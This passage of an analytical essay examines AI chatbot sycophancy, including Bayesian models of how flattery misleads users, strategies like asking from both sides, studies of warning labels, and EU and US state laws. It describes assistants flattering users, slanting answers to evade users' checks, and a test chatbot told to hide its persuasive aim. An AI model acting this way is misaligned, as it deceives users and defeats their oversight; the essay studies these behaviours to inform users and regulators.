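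An assistant could disclose a random sample of the facts instead of all of them. The naive user's assumption that the facts were chosen at random would then be true. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default assistant. But most questions have no agreed list of facts to sample from, and a developer who chose the list could slant it.

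An assistant that can't see the user's opinion could still guess it. Random guesses do no lasting harm, because they favour each side equally often. But if the assistant always guesses the popular view, and that view is false, every user gets answers slanted the same way, and false certainty is stable once such answers exceed one in six. Opinions are also hard to hide, since people in Leung and Urminsky's studies tended to reveal their beliefs by how they worded a search.

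### Asking from both sides

The user can get some of the same protection without any disclosure. Suppose she is estimating a number, and the assistant shifts its answer by a fixed amount towards whichever side she seems to favour. She asks once as though she expected a high number and once as though she expected a low one, and it answers 7 and 3. Then

$$\text{truth}=\frac{7+3}{2}=5,\qquad \text{slant}=\frac{7-3}{2}=2$$

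She has learned both quantities from two answers, though she could not have learned either from one answer alone. If the answers are noisy, she needs more pairs to average out the noise, but the slant still cancels.

On a yes-or-no question, the same habit protects even a naive user who doesn't know why she is doing it. If she voices each view half the time, whatever she believes, the share of reports that support a true claim is

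$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.6+0.4\pi)+0.6(1-\pi)\bigr]=0.6-0.1\pi$$

This share is above one half unless every answer is flattery, so the 1/6 threshold for stable false certainty disappears. At a sycophancy rate of π = 0.5, the user becomes 99% sure of the truth after an average of 120 answers. If the assistant chooses between two true facts, the share is 60% at every sycophancy rate, the same as with an impartial assistant.

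Cheng and Reshidi open their paper with two illustrative conversations about intermittent fasting. One user suggests that it is well supported, and the assistant replies that studies have found clear benefits for weight and metabolism. Another suggests that it is a fad, and the assistant replies that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. Each reply supports the view the user suggested. The two replies are compatible, and they are more useful together: fasting seems to work, but no better than other diets.

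The user has to ask the two questions in separate conversations, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a model may give up a position it has taken when the user presses the opposite view. A second answer in the same conversation may therefore reflect the pressure more than the evidence.

Asking from both sides removes only the part of the slant that follows the user. If a sponsor's interests add 1 to every answer, the midpoint is too high by 1. The method also assumes that the assistant slants its answers equally far in both directions. Answers of 7 and 3 would also fit a truth of 4, with a slant of 3 towards high numbers and 1 towards low ones. When an assistant draws all its examples from the user's guess, support averages 50% whether the claim is true or false, so alternating sides stops her from becoming permanently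 certain but can't teach her anything about the world.

Researchers already use this method to measure sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models 60 standard messages covering 30 decisions, with each decision written once for a user leaning one way and once for a user leaning the other. A developer or regulator could do the same for any topic.

### Which answers to check

How much users gain from verifying a chatbot's answers depends on which answers they verify. An assistant that invents facts to please the user invents only facts that support her view, so every answer that contradicts her is true. If she checks only the answers that surprise her, she will find them all correct and may come to trust the assistant more.

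Checking answers that agree with the user works much better. If she is nearly sure of a falsehood and half the answers are flattery, 26% of the answers that agree with her are made up, so checking ten of them would expose at least one fabrication 95% of the time. But if the assistant selects from true facts, she could check every answer and find nothing wrong, because the problem is the facts it left out.

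Her habits may also affect what a company gains from slanting the answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company wants an assistant that is less reliable than advertised on her topic to pass for the advertised one. Let *T* be the assistant's own best estimate and *Y* the answer it gives, both measured from what the user already believes, and let α(*Y*) be the chance that she checks that answer. The company then tries to minimise

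$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+D_0\,E[\alpha(Y)]+\frac{1}{2v}E\bigl[\alpha(Y)(Y-T)^2\bigr]$$

*Q* is the distribution of the assistant's answers, and *P* is the distribution that an assistant as reliable as advertised would produce. The first term therefore measures how much the answers alone reveal that the assistant's reliability differs from what was advertised. This term gives a less reliable assistant an incentive to exaggerate, since a reliable one gives bolder answers.

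The other two terms are penalties for being checked. *D*₀ is how much checking an honest answer lowers, on average, the user's log-odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. The last term is the extra penalty for moving the answer away from the assistant's own estimate, where *v* is the variance of the truth around a reliable assistant's answers.

If she checks every answer with the same probability, the second term is the same whatever the company does, so the company does better by exaggerating. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the advertised assistant's estimates explain 97% of the variation in the truth, but the real assistant's estimates explain only 30%. Their formula implies that the real assistant's estimates should move 80% further from her starting view than its evidence warrants if she never checks, 19% further if she checks a quarter of the answers, and 6% further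 if she checks them all.

If she checks surprising answers more often, the second term rewards the assistant for staying close to what she already thinks. The assistant loses a lot from a check in the example, where *D*₀ is about 9.6 in log-odds. Cheng and Reshidi calculate the best policy when the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches her view to one quarter for a very surprising one. Under that policy, the assistant shifts about 85% of its estimates towards her view and exaggerates the rest.

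This is a problem for the usual advice, because checking whatever seems surprising is a natural way to follow it. Checking this way can even be rational, for instance when a user is blamed for a mistake only if an assistant's answer led her to depart from normal practice. A user who wants to avoid rewarding flattery could decide which answers to check before reading them. That would still reward exaggeration, but less so the more answers she checked.

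The user in this model already knows the assistant's reporting policy, but disclosing its reliability could help. If the company advertised the assistant's exact reliability on her topic, the assistant would have no other level of reliability to imitate, and all three terms would be zero when it reported honestly. If she instead judges its reliability on her tax question by a single impressive score on graduate mathematics, the gap between the reliability she assumes and its actual reliability makes slanting worthwhile.

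### Experiments with warnings and labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested the simplest disclosure, a warning label. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

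The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity, and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it.

The contrast in the paper's title is less sharp in the data. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than they reduced some of the ratings of the chatbot. The confidence intervals run from no effect to reductions of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The experiment shows that any effect of these warnings is small, but it doesn't rule one out. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel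 and Ju's study of political discussions, in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes.

The banner would affect an ideal user far more. In the running example, a user who had assumed the assistant was impartial, and now thought every sycophancy rate equally likely, would update two thirds less on the first agreeable answer. The banner may have had a weak effect on participants because they already expected some flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons. People may think flattery works on others but not on themselves, and it may influence them by making them feel understood, which the labels did not change.

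A more specific disclosure had a much larger effect in a different setting. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Some participants saw no disclosure, some saw a prominent AI label, and others saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for.

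| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label gave people no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. The instructions did give them new information about how the chatbot chose what to say, and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues.

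The remaining shift may be justified, because someone who knows that an advocate is showing her only one side can still learn from the facts, as the user of the truthful flatterer does. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not calculate how far a well-informed person should have moved, so people may have discounted the chatbot too little or too much. They chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and they note that the effect of such disclosures might fade as people get used to them.

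Disclosing the rule worked in one experiment and warning about it failed in the other, but this may not explain the different results, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The first chatbot argued for a fixed position on public policy, while the second told people that they had behaved well in a personal dispute, which they may have been more eager to believe. Showing people the actual instructions of a sycophantic chatbot would help to separate these explanations.

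Training users seems to help only partly. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested an intervention meant to improve people's understanding of AI and their prompting. It improved the AI's advice by making it less likely to copy users' incorrect rankings directly. Users' errors still affected the answers through the rest of the conversation, which worsened both the advice and people's final performance.

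Some people recognise flattery and don't mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite four studies in which some participants who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others thought it acceptable or even desirable. One participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". *Alignment Without Understanding* cites experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they knew the flattery was insincere. Cheng and colleagues found that participants had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and integrity. Disclosure corrects false beliefs about the assistant, so it can do little for someone who already understands the assistant correctly and wants the agreement for its own sake.

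### What developers publish

According to Cheng and Reshidi, OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had withdrawn a sycophantic model update, and it attributed the sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the best-known admission of sycophancy by a developer, and its explanation of the cause is useful to people who design training. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, though, a company can have a reason to flatter even when nothing in training rewards agreement.

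Withdrawing an assistant does not undo the beliefs its answers produced. Suppose a naive user has voiced doubt about a true claim 100 times to an assistant with π = 0.5, and has received the expected 30 supporting and 70 opposing reports. She now gives odds of about 11 million to 1 that the claim is false. If the developer replaces the assistant with an impartial one without explanation, she needs another 200 answers on average to return to even odds. If the developer instead tells her that half the old answers were flattery and explains how the flattery worked, she can reinterpret them at once, and her odds become about 17 to 1 in favour of the truth. This requires her to remember the old answers and the developer to know the rate of flattery.

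Anthropic's figures for Claude come closer to what she would need, because they vary by topic and model version. But she still can't learn from them how many answers in a sycophantic conversation the flattery affected, or by how much. The scores in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, have the same weakness if they come from test questions unlike her own.

A published behaviour specification describes how a developer wants an assistant to choose its answers, but the user has to interpret the answers it actually gives. If she reads a rule against flattery and assumes the assistant follows it perfectly, she is again using the naive user's model.

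### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with AI. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcement that day. The rule took effect on schedule while penalties for high-risk systems remained on hold, as Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. The rule requires providers to disclose that the source is AI, but not how it selects what to say. The label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also identified the source as AI, and it had no meaningful effect.

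Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that another EU law, the regulation on political advertising, is a better template. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main logic behind the targeting. For a chatbot with a sponsor, such disclosures would reveal the direction of a slant that users can't detect by comparing answers. The regulation doesn't apply to chatbots, however, and a company could misstate its purpose, so they argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

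*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve US states have passed, nine of which take effect only in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most add protections for minors, and several bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. None of the common requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify would make providers tell users how an assistant selects its answers.

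New York has gone further by restricting the behaviour itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that prohibits a list of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The list in the bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), includes "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers most general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Operators can offer the prohibited features only to users they have established are not minors.

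A ban changes the selection rule, so it can protect a user who knows nothing about it. It doesn't have to eliminate flattery. In the running example, a naive user eventually learns the truth if flattery stays below one answer in six, or one in eleven if the evidence is weak. But the bill doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and ABC News quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. One workable test for regulators would be to ask an assistant the same question from both sides and measure how much its answers depend on the opinion the user has just stated.

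Another item on New York's list would bar chatbots from using personal matters that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make it harder to tailor answers to a minor's long-held belief, though the minor could restate it.

California's governor signed a law on chatbots and children in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans. Time limits reduce the number of slanted answers a child receives and leave more time for other sources, but they don't change which way the answers are slanted.

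A June version of the bill would also have required measures against "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. *SB 1119* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the committee analysis of that version, defines sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. This definition is narrower than the tendency that misleads the naive user, who goes wrong whatever the reason for the flattery. Under the same version, independent auditors would report each year to the state's attorney general, who would keep the reports confidential but let qualified researchers study anonymised and aggregated data. These audits may lead companies to improve their assistants, but users can't correct for an assistant's slant using reports they aren't allowed to see.

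Both states' rules on sycophancy are about children. Eugene Torres was 42, so once a company had established his age, New York's law would have allowed its chatbot to flatter him without disclosing that it was doing so.
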